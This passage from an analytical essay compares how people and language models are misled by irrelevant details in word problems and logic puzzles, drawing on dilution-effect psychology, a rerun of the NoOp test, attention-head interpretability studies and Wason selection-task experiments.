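The French children who worked out the captain's age may also have been inferring what their teacher wanted. Strohmaier and colleagues note that the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld called such behaviour the suspension of sense-making. The children's inference is about the lesson as a whole and doesn't depend on why the writer chose any particular detail.

Models may follow the same convention. Strohmaier and colleagues began every prompt by telling the model that it was solving a mathematical word problem, as a pupil in a mathematics lesson would assume. The models declined to answer about a third of the nonsensical problems, mostly ones like the captain's, where the question has nothing to do with the facts. On one problem, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches and wrote that this was "unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

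One would expect that remark from a solver that sees the difficulty and goes along with the exercise anyway. But such remarks were uncommon. Models mentioned the difficulty and then calculated anyway on between 3% (GPT-3.5-turbo) and 16% (o3) of the nonsensical problems. A model might also detect a difficulty without mentioning it, so these figures don't measure how often the models detected that a problem made no sense.

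### Facts that weaken a judgement

Psychologists have studied the relevance assumption most closely through the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported in 1981 that people who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about his grades. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

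*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) tested whether people would be less swayed by irrelevant details if they had to justify their answers. In the study, 160 students read descriptions of a student called Robert and a psychotherapy patient called David, then predicted Robert's grade average and the likelihood that David was a child abuser. Some descriptions contained only useful facts, while others added details such as Robert playing tennis a few times a month or David liking to tell jokes. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each added fact useless for the prediction.

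Half the students believed their answers were confidential. The rest expected a recorded interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the midpoint (a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David).

| Prediction | Expected an interview | Useful facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
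| Robert's grades | No | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Robert's grades | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| David's likelihood of abuse | No | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| David's likelihood of abuse | Yes | 2.55 | 0.45 |

Expecting an interview made the dilution worse. It also led students to make more extreme predictions when the extra facts were useful, so it didn't simply make them cautious. In the thoughts they wrote down, some students worked hard to find a use for the irrelevant facts. One took Robert's never having dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and thought this would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial.

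Tetlock and Boettger offer two readings of this. Statistically, an irrelevant fact doesn't make a good predictor less reliable, so the students were wrong. But an experiment resembles a conversation, and people in conversation seldom say things unrelated to the subject. A student could reasonably assume that the researchers had chosen the facts for a purpose, especially if they were about to ask him how he had used them.

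Professional auditors show the effect too, according to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), although earlier studies of auditors had found that accountability did not change its size.

### When nobody vouches for the detail

If the relevance assumption causes dilution, removing the assumption should remove the effect. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) warned half of their participants that some information in a sales scenario might not be relevant to their task. Dilution disappeared when the warning called the usual rules of conversation into question.

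In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data and found at most weak support for this conclusion. Neither his own experiment with 224 people nor a meta-analysis of the available studies supported it. In his experiment, only people with a strong need for structure showed dilution, which is hard to explain by a rule that nearly everyone follows. Igou (2007) defended the original finding in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, and Kemmelmeier (2007) rejected most of Igou's objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened*.

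Tetlock and Boettger told all their students that they might or might not find the information useful, and which answer to give if they found none of it useful. The students still diluted their predictions. These instructions are worded much like Igou and Bless's warning, so such a warning isn't always enough to remove the effect.

A stricter test is whether irrelevant facts still influence people who have recognised them as irrelevant. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ran three experiments with 259 people. Telling them to distinguish the useful facts from the useless ones didn't reduce dilution, which disappeared only when they removed the useless facts before making a judgement. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant product information weakened consumers' belief in a product's benefit even after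 they had acknowledged it was irrelevant. People who have just dismissed a fact can hardly be assuming that it matters.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had thought the effect occurs because people judge how closely someone resembles a typical case, such as a student with poor grades. This explanation doesn't depend on conversation. A student who hardly studies fits well, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants fits less well. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, support this kind of account by showing that added facts can weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies with 2,585 people in which irrelevant facts made judgements of both good and bad people less extreme, as this account predicts.

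Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep participants from treating the details as something the experimenter was telling them. Participants read about a real court case in which a man called Siem was accused of assault, and estimated how likely he was to be guilty. One witness reported that Siem had threatened the victim. For some participants, a second witness added that Siem took long strides and wore bright clothes. Average belief in his guilt rose from 59% to 66% among participants who read only the first statement, and went from 63% to 61% among those who read both.

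Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution doesn't depend on whether the experimenter seems to endorse the facts. But courts are supposed to hear relevant evidence, and a juror could easily think a suspect's walk and clothes might help identify him. The second witness was also unreliable, which could have cast doubt on the whole case. In a follow-up, irrelevant testimony weakened the case when it came from an unreliable witness but not from a reliable one. One might expect the opposite if people were looking for the point of a remark, since a reliable witness is more likely to have one. However, the reliable witness spoke after an unreliable witness whose accusation hadn't raised belief in Siem's guilt, so there was little to dilute.

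Randomly drawn beads offer a cleaner test because nobody chooses their colour to communicate something. In one experiment, people estimated the chance that a series of beads came from Box A, which was 70% white and 30% red, rather than Box B, which had the opposite mix. After two white beads, the average estimate was 69.3%. It fell to 64.0% after another white and a red, and to 60.6% after one more of each.

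A white bead and a red bead together are equally likely from either box, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. The correct answer was therefore the same all three times:

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%$$

Tetlock and Boettger accept that dilution is a clear error in tasks like this. Conversational assumptions may still contribute a little, because asking for a new estimate after each pair could suggest that the answer should change. But people seem able to dilute their judgements even when no one has vouched for the extra information.

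These experiments are also quite different from arithmetic problems. An irrelevant fact can pull a prediction towards the average because people blend it with the rest, but blending can't explain an answer of 185 kiwis. The chips problem is closer, and there the relevance assumption explains only part of what people do. Most people still added up all three prices when they had chosen the numbers themselves. They had equal reason to assume that the water and the gum mattered whether the prices were round or awkward, yet awkward prices produced more lures, so something else must account for the difference.

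### Filtering the NoOp clauses

In March 2026, researchers reran the NoOp test on models to see whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their clauses, so the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. It added a clause to each of 1,000 problems built from the original 100 templates, and 945 of the results were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classed each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classed only 117, or 12%, as truly irrelevant.

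The researchers gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current during the original test. With all the clauses included, accuracy fell by about as much as it had in 2024. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Progress in AI can't explain the smaller drop, because the old GPT-4o also did well on the filtered problems.

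Some of the clauses that passed would tempt a careless solver. One offered 15% off to anyone who bought at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. A solver who used every number or reacted to the word "discount" would get the wrong answer, so the models seem to have understood that the condition didn't apply. Another clause said that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which is much easier to ignore.

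Several of the rejected clauses were relevant. In one, a later review found that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points instead of three. A good solver would lower his total and be marked wrong, because the answer key still had the old total. Part of the drop on the unfiltered problems therefore came from mistakes in the answer key.

The researchers conclude that models are reasonable to act on such clauses. The results fit that conclusion, but the filter has a serious weakness, because GPT-5.5 may have called a clause ambiguous when it was itself inclined to act on it. If models share an error, an auditor that makes the same error will tend to remove the problems that reveal it, and the models will appear accurate on the rest. The pattern-matching view predicts the same outcome, because a clause that resembles a familiar instruction to subtract will incline both the auditor and the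 solver to act on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5 did. Agreement between the two was poor, with a kappa of 0.32. Opus rejected nearly two-thirds of the clauses even though it had written them under instructions to make them irrelevant. This makes it doubtful that either model was applying a clear standard of relevance. However, the drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor chose the problems, so the main result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's choices.

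The filtered sample was also small, with only 117 problems, so each one counted for almost a percentage point. A real drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but not a drop of 30 points.

The rerun also doesn't establish what was wrong with the original clauses. Two sets of clauses can lower accuracy by the same amount for different reasons, and Opus may have written more clauses like the one about Qasim's baskets than Mirzadeh and colleagues did. Nobody asked people to judge the new clauses or solve the problems, whereas in Tetlock and Boettger's study people had rated every irrelevant fact in advance. If most people also gave the answers that the test marked wrong, it would be hard to count those answers as mistakes by the models, but ambiguity would be a poor explanation for them if people easily ignored the clauses.

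Earlier tests of warnings only modestly support the relevance view. A warning recovered only part of Codex's lost accuracy. Solved examples with useless clauses didn't help Llama3-8B, though they should have made it clear that the problem writer includes such clauses. Both models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, and they may have failed to use the information in their prompts.

### Saying that the details are random

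A better test would vary what solvers are told about where the details came from. One group would read that a program had added a sentence to each problem, picked at random from a list. Another would read that the writer had included every sentence for a reason, and a third would get no explanation. People and models would solve identically worded problems, with and without the added sentence, and the researchers would record how often each group gave the lure.

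If solvers use a detail because they infer that the writer meant it to matter, they should fall for the lure much less often when they know the details are random, because a detail's presence is then no longer evidence that it matters. They should fall for it more often when they believe every detail has a purpose. If a phrase such as "smaller than average" simply triggers a subtraction, their beliefs about the details should make little difference.

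Any warning might also make solvers more careful, so the group without an explanation should get an equally long reminder to read closely. People would need to check the added sentences first, since a program could insert one that changes the problem, such as a correction to Qasim's score. Solvers would still have to read each detail, because some could affect the answer by chance.

After each answer, the researchers could ask whether the added sentence mattered to it. A solver who answers 185 and says that the small kiwis should be left out has misread the writer but reasoned consistently. A solver who answers 185 but says that size makes no difference has contradicted their own reasoning. If the explanation stopped the detail from misleading people but not models, the relevance assumption would explain the human errors but not the models' errors.

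## The view that the causes differ: limited working memory in people, attention heads in models

A result like that would mean similar errors had different causes, and there are good reasons to expect this. People solve problems using working memory, which can hold and work on only a few things at a time. They also get tired, and they often settle for the first answer that looks right. Models don't have these limits, at least not in the same form. Each time a model writes a token, its attention heads can draw on the whole prompt, and it processes its thousandth problem the same way as its first. If people use irrelevant details because they are short of memory or energy, the cause in models must be different.

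A person solving the kiwi problem has the whole text available, as a model does, but still has to double one number, add the result to two others, keep track of the question and decide whether size matters. Wiley and Jarosz (2012), in *Working Memory Capacity, Attentional Focus, and Problem Solving*, argue that people rely on working memory to interpret word problems and to resist irrelevant information in them.

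The claim about energy is weaker. In the chips problem, people gave the lure answer more often when the sums were harder, which fits a limit on attention better than a wish to save effort.

### Solvers who pick out numbers and keywords

Weak solvers often seem to work from a few words and numbers rather than from the situation the problem describes. Suppose a bottle of wine costs 7 euros at Aldi, 2 euros more than at Boni, and the problem asks for the cost of four bottles at Boni. A bottle there costs 5 euros, so the answer is 20 euros. A solver who sees "more" and adds will get 9 euros a bottle and answer 36.

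Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, call this approach direct translation. They proposed that unsuccessful solvers plan from the numbers and keywords, while successful solvers plan from a mental model of the situation. Their first experiment tracked where undergraduates looked as they worked on two-step problems like the one about wine. Unsuccessful solvers looked more at the numbers and at terms such as "more than", according to *The Development of Strategies for Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (2023). The second experiment compared the two groups' memory for a problem's meaning and its exact wording. Someone who has pictured the two shops should remember that Boni is cheaper, even after forgetting whether the text said "more" or "less". The researchers found support for their proposal in both experiments.

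The researchers had sorted the students by whether they made errors on problems with a misleading keyword, so those errors can't also count as evidence of how the students planned. The eye movements and the memory test are separate evidence, but the eye movements are ambiguous, because people may look at a number for a long time either because they are relying on it or because they are stuck.

van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009), in *The consistency effect depends on markedness*, found that weak solvers don't always use direct translation. From 60 Dutch children aged 10 to 12, they picked the 20 who made the fewest errors on word problems and the 20 who made the most. When the misleading keyword was "more than", the weaker children spent longer looking back at the important parts of the problem, and they made no more errors than when the keyword was helpful. When it was "less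 than", which is harder to process, they didn't look back for longer and they did make more errors.

The weaker children could apparently build a mental model, but they stopped doing so when the language got harder. Limited working memory could explain this, because direct translation requires little of it. They scored lower on a memory test, but also on reading comprehension, which could explain the same pattern.

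Every number in these problems is needed, and a misleading word suggests the wrong operation. The problems show how weak solvers end up choosing that operation, but not what happens when a problem includes an irrelevant number.

### Remembering the pizzeria

In *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999) studied irrelevant details more directly. They screened 300 fourth-graders in Milan and Trieste and chose 15 who were poor at word problems and 18 who were good at them. The two groups had the same average age and similar vocabulary scores. They then tested the children repeatedly over two school years.

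In one test, the children heard sentences such as "The cow has four legs and one tail", said whether each was true, and then tried to recall the last word of every sentence in the set. Good solvers recalled 13.2 of the 18 last words on average, and poor solvers recalled 10.5. But poor solvers also gave 3.6 words from elsewhere in the sentences, compared with 1.1 for good solvers, so both groups gave a little over 14 words in total.

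The same thing happened with word problems. In one, four good friends at a pizzeria each have a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500, and the child has to work out the bill and the change from 50,000. The children heard each problem once and tried to recall only the relevant information, which included the prices but not the friendship or the pizzeria. The table shows the average results over 12 problems.

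| | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant details recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Problems solved | 2.5 | 8.8 |

To check whether the poor solvers simply couldn't tell which details mattered, Passolunghi and colleagues gave the children new written problems and asked them to underline the information they needed. Poor solvers underlined 95% of the relevant information, and good solvers 99%. Poor solvers also underlined more of the irrelevant information (31% against 21%), but the difference was not statistically significant. When simply asked to repeat lists of words, both groups managed about four words.

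This fits poorly with the idea that people have too few memory slots. The poor solvers had as many slots as the good ones but filled more of them with irrelevant details. Passolunghi and colleagues conclude that these children had trouble inhibiting irrelevant information, or keeping it from coming to mind once they had processed it. They leave open whether poor inhibition was the basic problem or whether the children lacked the attention that inhibition requires.

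*Working memory and cognitive abilities in children with specific difficulties* (Cornoldi, 2000) again reports that poor solvers let more irrelevant items into memory. They were also worse at simply remembering numbers, though not words. Since word problems are full of numbers, storage may matter too.

Both studies compare children who already differed, so they can't show that poor inhibition causes errors on word problems. Struggling with mathematics could also leave a child unsure what to remember. The irrelevant details in the pizza problem were parts of the story, not extra numbers that a child could mistakenly use in a calculation.

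### Four stages inside a model

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the point inside a model where a NoOp clause causes errors. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers.

They divide solving a word problem into four stages. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the solver must find how much she makes. The solver first strips away the story, leaving an amount produced, two amounts used and a price. The second stage, operation planning, is working out that the amounts used must be subtracted from the amount produced and the remainder multiplied by the price. The solver then puts in the numbers, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and calculates the answer, $18.

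Qu and Gomes looked for these stages in Llama by training simple classifiers to read information from its internal state just before it gave an answer. Up to layer 22, the classifiers could often identify the people and objects mentioned in the problem, but after that their accuracy fell to chance. The numbers became readable at layer 40, and the answer between layers 40 and 80. Planning was harder to find because a classifier needs one correct label to train on, and the same plan can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes instead located it by activation patching between pairs of problems that differed by one operation. Planning appeared to finish at layer 36.

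The classifiers worked on problems that Llama had answered correctly without writing any steps. Llama solved only 24% of problems this way, compared with 95% when it wrote steps. The first boundary was also clear when Llama wrote steps, but the later ones were harder to see because the steps already contained the numbers and the answer.

### A harmless clause with the same number

A NoOp clause makes a problem longer and adds a number, and either change could cause errors regardless of what the clause means. Qu and Gomes therefore wrote a filler clause for each NoOp clause, with the same number in a harmless setting. For the kiwi problem, a filler might mention that Oliver has a 5 on his shirt. They padded the shorter version so both were the same length. They also wrote fillers with no digits.

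The table shows how many percentage points each kind of clause took off three models' accuracy when the models wrote out their steps.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, same number as the NoOp clause | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| NoOp clause | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra length did almost no harm. An extra number did some, but most of the damage came from what the clause said about it.

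Qu and Gomes then took 346 pairs in which Llama solved the filler version and failed the NoOp version. At one layer at a time, they replaced its internal states for the NoOp problem with those for the filler problem and let it write out a solution. They measured the effect as

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{NoOp}}}{\ell_{\text{filler}} - \ell_{\text{NoOp}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the final answer. If $\ell$ was −6 with the NoOp clause and −1 with the filler, a patch that raised it to −3.5 would score 0.5.

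The score was 1.00 up to layer 22, so replacing the clause by then worked as well as never including it. By layer 36 the score had fallen to 0.10, and replacing the clause hardly helped because Llama had already read the information it would use from it. The score fell across the layers where earlier tests had located planning, so Qu and Gomes conclude that the clause corrupts the plan. If the clause had instead made the model put the wrong number into a correct plan, the score should have stayed high until about layer 40. The score roughly followed that pattern when the two problems differed only in their numbers, although it had already dropped to 0.62 by layer 39.

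### Turning heads up and switching them off

To find the attention heads involved, Qu and Gomes looked for the first sentence in each faulty solution that used the number from the NoOp clause. They then estimated how much each head's attention to the clause pushed the model towards or away from starting that sentence. They found 163 heads between layers 23 and 36 that pushed towards it and 134 that pushed away.

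Doubling the output of the 134 heads that pushed away corrected 51% of the problems Llama had got wrong, while doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%. Almost any disturbance must therefore have been able to reverse some of the failures, and the chosen heads' contribution is nearer to 32 points than to 51. The random heads also came from other layers, so a comparison with random heads from layers 23 to 36 would show whether these particular heads matter or any heads in that range would have the same effect.

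More surprisingly, doubling the 163 heads that pushed towards the distractor also helped, correcting 33% of the failures. If the main function of those heads were to distract the model, strengthening them should have caused more failures. Qu and Gomes explain that their estimate covers only what a head does directly by reading the clause, whereas doubling a head strengthens everything it does. The heads seem to be used for planning in general, which includes handling irrelevant clauses, sometimes badly.

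The results of switching these heads off support this reading. On plain problems that Llama normally solved, accuracy fell to 47% without the 134 heads, to 6% without the 163, and to 2% without either set. It stayed at 98% when the researchers switched off random heads. Two people classified samples of the new errors without knowing which heads were off. They agreed that 91% of the errors were planning failures when both sets were off, compared with 10% when random heads were off.

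In one problem, for example, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, and the task is to find how long it takes to cover the whole city. The answer is 5,572 minutes. With randomly chosen attention heads turned off, Llama planned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it answered 398.

The answer of 398, though, comes from a damaged model that left out a step, not from a model responding to a distractor. The experiment is good evidence that these heads do planning, but the claim that NoOp clauses disrupt planning rests mainly on the patching.

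The layers also matched in Gemma and Qwen, but the roles of the heads differed. Removing the heads that pushed towards the distractor lowered accuracy most in Gemma, as in Llama, while in Qwen removing the heads that pushed away from it did the most harm. Doubling the heads helped both models less than it had helped Llama. So even models of the same general design seem to handle irrelevant clauses somewhat differently.

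### Words that come back because they were there

Models also have a simpler weakness that doesn't depend on planning. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model becomes more likely to output any word that appears in its prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, a model is more likely to answer "Ottawa" to a question about the colour of a mango's flesh if the prompt first states that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Similarly, putting the single word "Promotion" before the question makes the model more likely to answer "Promotion".

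The effect appeared in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama with up to 13 billion parameters. A word's probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, but it usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so the right answer could easily stay ahead. In tests on capital cities with Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer remained the model's top choice on average, although the distracting word climbed from about 1,757th place to 38th. Such a rise could matter when a model is unsure of the answer, but it changed very little on easy questions.

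Meaning also affected the size of the effect. False statements, such as the claim that bananas are green inside, raised the probability of their last word more than true statements did.

Niu and colleagues then searched for attention heads that produced the effect. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 out of 1,024. When they turned those heads off, the distracting text raised the distracting word only from 1,707th place to 1,290th, and the model did almost as well as before on other tasks. But questions about other subjects, such as currencies or the colour of fruit, depended on different sets of heads.

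Entrainment can explain only part of the harm that NoOp clauses do. In the kiwi problem, it could make a model more likely to write "5", but the model would still have to subtract it, and the lure, 185, isn't in the prompt. The filler clauses roughly measure how much the number alone contributes. Llama's score fell about 4 points more when a harmless clause contained the number than when it had no digits, out of a total drop of 17 points. In Gemma and Qwen, too, the number accounted for no more than a quarter of the drop. The true share could be larger, because the words around the number can also become more likely, and because entrainment depends on meaning.

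People doing careful arithmetic don't seem to make similar errors, such as answering "Promotion" to a question about mangoes. The closest human parallel may be priming, in which something a person has just seen comes to mind more easily. Passolunghi and colleagues found something like this when they had children tap the table whenever they heard an animal's name. The children recalled animal names more easily than other words, and were also most likely to include them by mistake. But that was a memory test, and Niu and colleagues say explicitly that their term implies no link to human psychology.

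### A shared stage without a shared cause

The findings about planning make people and models look more alike. A weak solver who adds 2 euros to the price of the wine and a model that subtracts five small kiwis both read the numbers and do the arithmetic correctly, but choose the wrong operation. There is also a parallel to inhibition, since poor solvers let irrelevant details back in, and Llama has heads that push against using the clause but are often too weak to prevent it. However, strengthening the heads that push toward using the clause also helped, which weakens the parallel.

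Some of this resemblance comes from how the stages were defined. Qu and Gomes based their four stages partly on theories of how people solve word problems, including the one by Hegarty and colleagues. An automatic rule set the boundaries between stages at the layers where the model's internal states changed most, but the stage names did not come from the model's activity. Anyone who sorts a model's errors into categories designed for people will find human-like errors, and a clause that seems to call for an operation will most likely be classified under planning.

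Psychologists also disagree about whether people have such stages. Strohmaier, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *The relation between text comprehension and computation in mathematical word-problem solving*, tracked the eye movements of 50 undergraduates as they solved 16 problems. Harder language affected how the students read the text early on, and harder mathematics affected them later, as a theory of stages would predict. But harder mathematics made them look longer at the story as well as the numbers, which suggests they kept both in a single mental picture. Putting the question first also changed how they looked at the numbers on first reading, so they were probably doing some of the mathematics before they finished the text.

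A stage means something different in a model than in a person. Llama runs all 80 of its layers for every token it writes, so it uses the planning layers hundreds of times in a long solution. A person may plan once, over several seconds, and then carry out the plan.

Even if people and models go wrong at the same stage, the causes could differ. A solver can form a bad plan because other details have crowded out part of the situation, because "smaller" usually goes with subtraction, or because the writer seems to want the small kiwis left out. All three would appear as planning failures, so finding the damage in layers 23 to 36 wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

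Finding attention heads that carry the irrelevant detail doesn't rule out the other explanations, because attention heads would carry it whatever the cause. Studdiford and Lupyan, for example, use content-sensitive heads as part of their argument that both people and models rely on pattern matching. Limited working memory explains why a person fails, but pointing to attention heads only identifies the parts of the model involved. Showing that the causes differ would require explaining why those heads pass on the irrelevant detail.

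The underlining task could help researchers look for that difference. Poor solvers could mostly pick out the information they needed but had trouble keeping the rest out of mind. The small model that Ye and colleagues trained seems to have failed earlier, by misclassifying what was needed before it wrote anything, but larger models may behave differently. Researchers could ask larger models to mark the relevant parts of each problem before solving it, and give people the same task with the same NoOp clauses. If people marked the small kiwis as irrelevant but subtracted them anyway, while models marked them as relevant, people and models would be getting 185 for different reasons.

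## Do people and models choose the same wrong answers?

Finding out what solvers think of a detail takes an extra test, but researchers already have large collections of wrong answers from people and models, and have compared them on logic puzzles, school problems, riddles and exam questions. Few of these questions contain an irrelevant detail like the small kiwis, but the comparisons show how closely people and models resemble each other beyond having similar scores.

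### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can mislead. Two solvers who each get 95 of 100 problems right will agree on 90 of them even if they never fail on the same one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be slightly below zero in that case.

But kappa has a ceiling when one solver is more accurate than the other. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $c_{exp}$ is again the agreement to expect by chance, the highest possible value is

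$$\kappa_{max} = \frac{1 - |p_1 - p_2| - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose a person gets 60% of problems right and a model gets 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of them. Even if the person failed every problem the model failed, they would agree on only 70%, so kappa could not exceed 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that kappa is always zero when one solver makes no mistakes and the other makes some. A very strong model will therefore look unlike people just because it makes so few mistakes. Kappa is easier to interpret when two solvers are equally accurate, since a value of 0.5 is then what you would get if one solver copied half its results from the other and got the rest independently. Kappa estimates are also noisy, and even with 400 problems the uncertainty range can be about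 0.2 wide.

Researchers can apply kappa to the answers themselves, so that two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. Many studies use a simpler measure, the correlation between how often people and models get each problem right. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 across 160 problems about finding the best explanation. This is stronger than the item-level agreement that Studdiford and Lupyan found within each type of everyday problem. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, compared with 85% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved.

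These problems seem to have had only two possible answers, since guessing would give a score of about 50%. If so, each problem had only one wrong answer to choose, and the test can't show whether people and models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle in 1966 that is better for comparing lures, because people's wrong answers to it follow a pattern. Each of four cards has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The sides facing up show 7, an even number, D and d. People must decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that every card with an odd number has a capital letter on the back.

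The answer is 7 and d. The 7 would break the rule if it had a small letter on the back, and the d would break it if it had an odd number. The D can't break the rule, because capital letters can go with even numbers too. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which fewer than 10% of people chose the right pair. A typical answer is 7 and D.

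This is distraction in a loose sense. The rule mentions capital letters, which seems to draw people to a card they have no logical reason to turn over. However, the D is more like a wrong option in a multiple-choice question than a detail added to a story.

### Why people turn over the D

Wason thought people were looking for cards that would confirm the rule. In 1973 Jonathan Evans and J. S. Lynch instead proposed matching bias, the tendency to pick items named in a rule even when the rule negates them.

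Other psychologists consider the choice more reasonable. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people pick the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule, much as a reader might decide that the small kiwis matter. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people choose the cards they are likely to learn most from, as they would when testing a claim about the world. Someone who suspects that a fertiliser turns leaves yellow would check the treated plants and the yellow ones. Checking every green plant would be of little use, because nearly all would be untreated. The D is like a yellow plant, and turning it over is reasonable if odd numbers and capital letters are both rare.

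People do much better when the rule is about a duty, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." They are more likely to check the case with blood and the case without gloves. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggested in 1985 that people learn general patterns for permissions and obligations and apply them to new cases. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that people evolved a special ability to catch those who break social agreements.

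Adding "not" to the original rule separates matching from confirmation, as the table shows.

| Rule | Correct cards | To confirm the rule | To match its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| If odd, then capital | 7, d | 7, D | 7, D |
| If odd, then not capital | 7, D | 7, d | 7, D |
| If not odd, then capital | Even, d | Even, D | 7, D |
| If not odd, then not capital | Even, D | Even, d | 7, D |

With the second rule, people still tend to choose 7 and D, which is now correct. Someone trying to confirm the rule would have switched to the d. This result favours matching over confirmation, but it doesn't rule out the relevance or information accounts, because adding "not" can also change which cards seem relevant or informative.

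### Models and the cards

Abe and colleagues gave nine open models 160 problems of this kind. Half the problems had rules about duties and half had arbitrary rules like the one about capital letters, with equal numbers of each pattern in the table. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the two right cards. These are the scores of six of the models when they were given no worked examples.

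| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 68% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 53% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 36% | 21% |

All nine models did better on rules about duties than on arbitrary rules, as people do. The best models were far more accurate on arbitrary rules than people are, but the comparison isn't exact. People's accuracy of under 10% comes from rules without "not", where matching gives the wrong answer, whereas matching gives the correct answer to a quarter of the models' problems. Abe and colleagues also didn't test people on their problems.

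Llama-3.3-70B clearly showed matching on the rules about duties. One card in each problem satisfied the second half of the rule and didn't need turning over, like the D in the original puzzle. Llama chose this card 62.5% of the time when the rule named it and never when the rule didn't. Another card broke the second half and did need turning over. Llama always chose it when the rule named it, but only 47.5% of the time otherwise.

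The reasoning models made a different kind of mistake on arbitrary rules. When the rule contained no "not", Qwen3-32B chose the card corresponding to the D in only 5% of problems, so it mostly avoided the usual human error. It chose the card corresponding to the even number in 25%, though the rule doesn't mention that card.

The wording of the problems may explain this. In the sample prompt, the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green, and the rule is that a card with a spiral has a primary colour on the back. The prompt doesn't rule out cards with shapes on both sides. A triangle card with a spiral on its back would break the rule, so a strictly logical solver should turn over the triangle too.

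The same reading explains another error. One rule was that a card without a musical note must not have a word for a feeling on the other side. Both gpt-oss models chose the two correct cards and also a card with the word "Fast", so Abe and colleagues marked their answers wrong. But "Fast" isn't a musical note, so the rule, taken literally, applies to that card too. Qwen3-14B chose the corresponding card in 50% of problems whose rule had "not" in its first half, where this reading requires it, and in 5% to 10% of the others. So some of these answers may be wrong only according to the answer key, like those to the problem about Qasim's baskets.

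Weaker models tended to follow the words of the rule, as people do, while stronger ones may have failed by reading it too literally. Lampinen and colleagues also found that people and models made different errors on this task.

### Fallacies that a theory predicts

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a theory of human reasoning to predict particular wrong answers. According to the theory, people treat a choice between possibilities as a question and the next fact as its answer. They keep the possibility that best fits the fact and tend to drop the others too soon.

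Suppose that either Mary has an ace and someone else has a king, or John has a queen and someone else has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is the true one. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said that it did follow.

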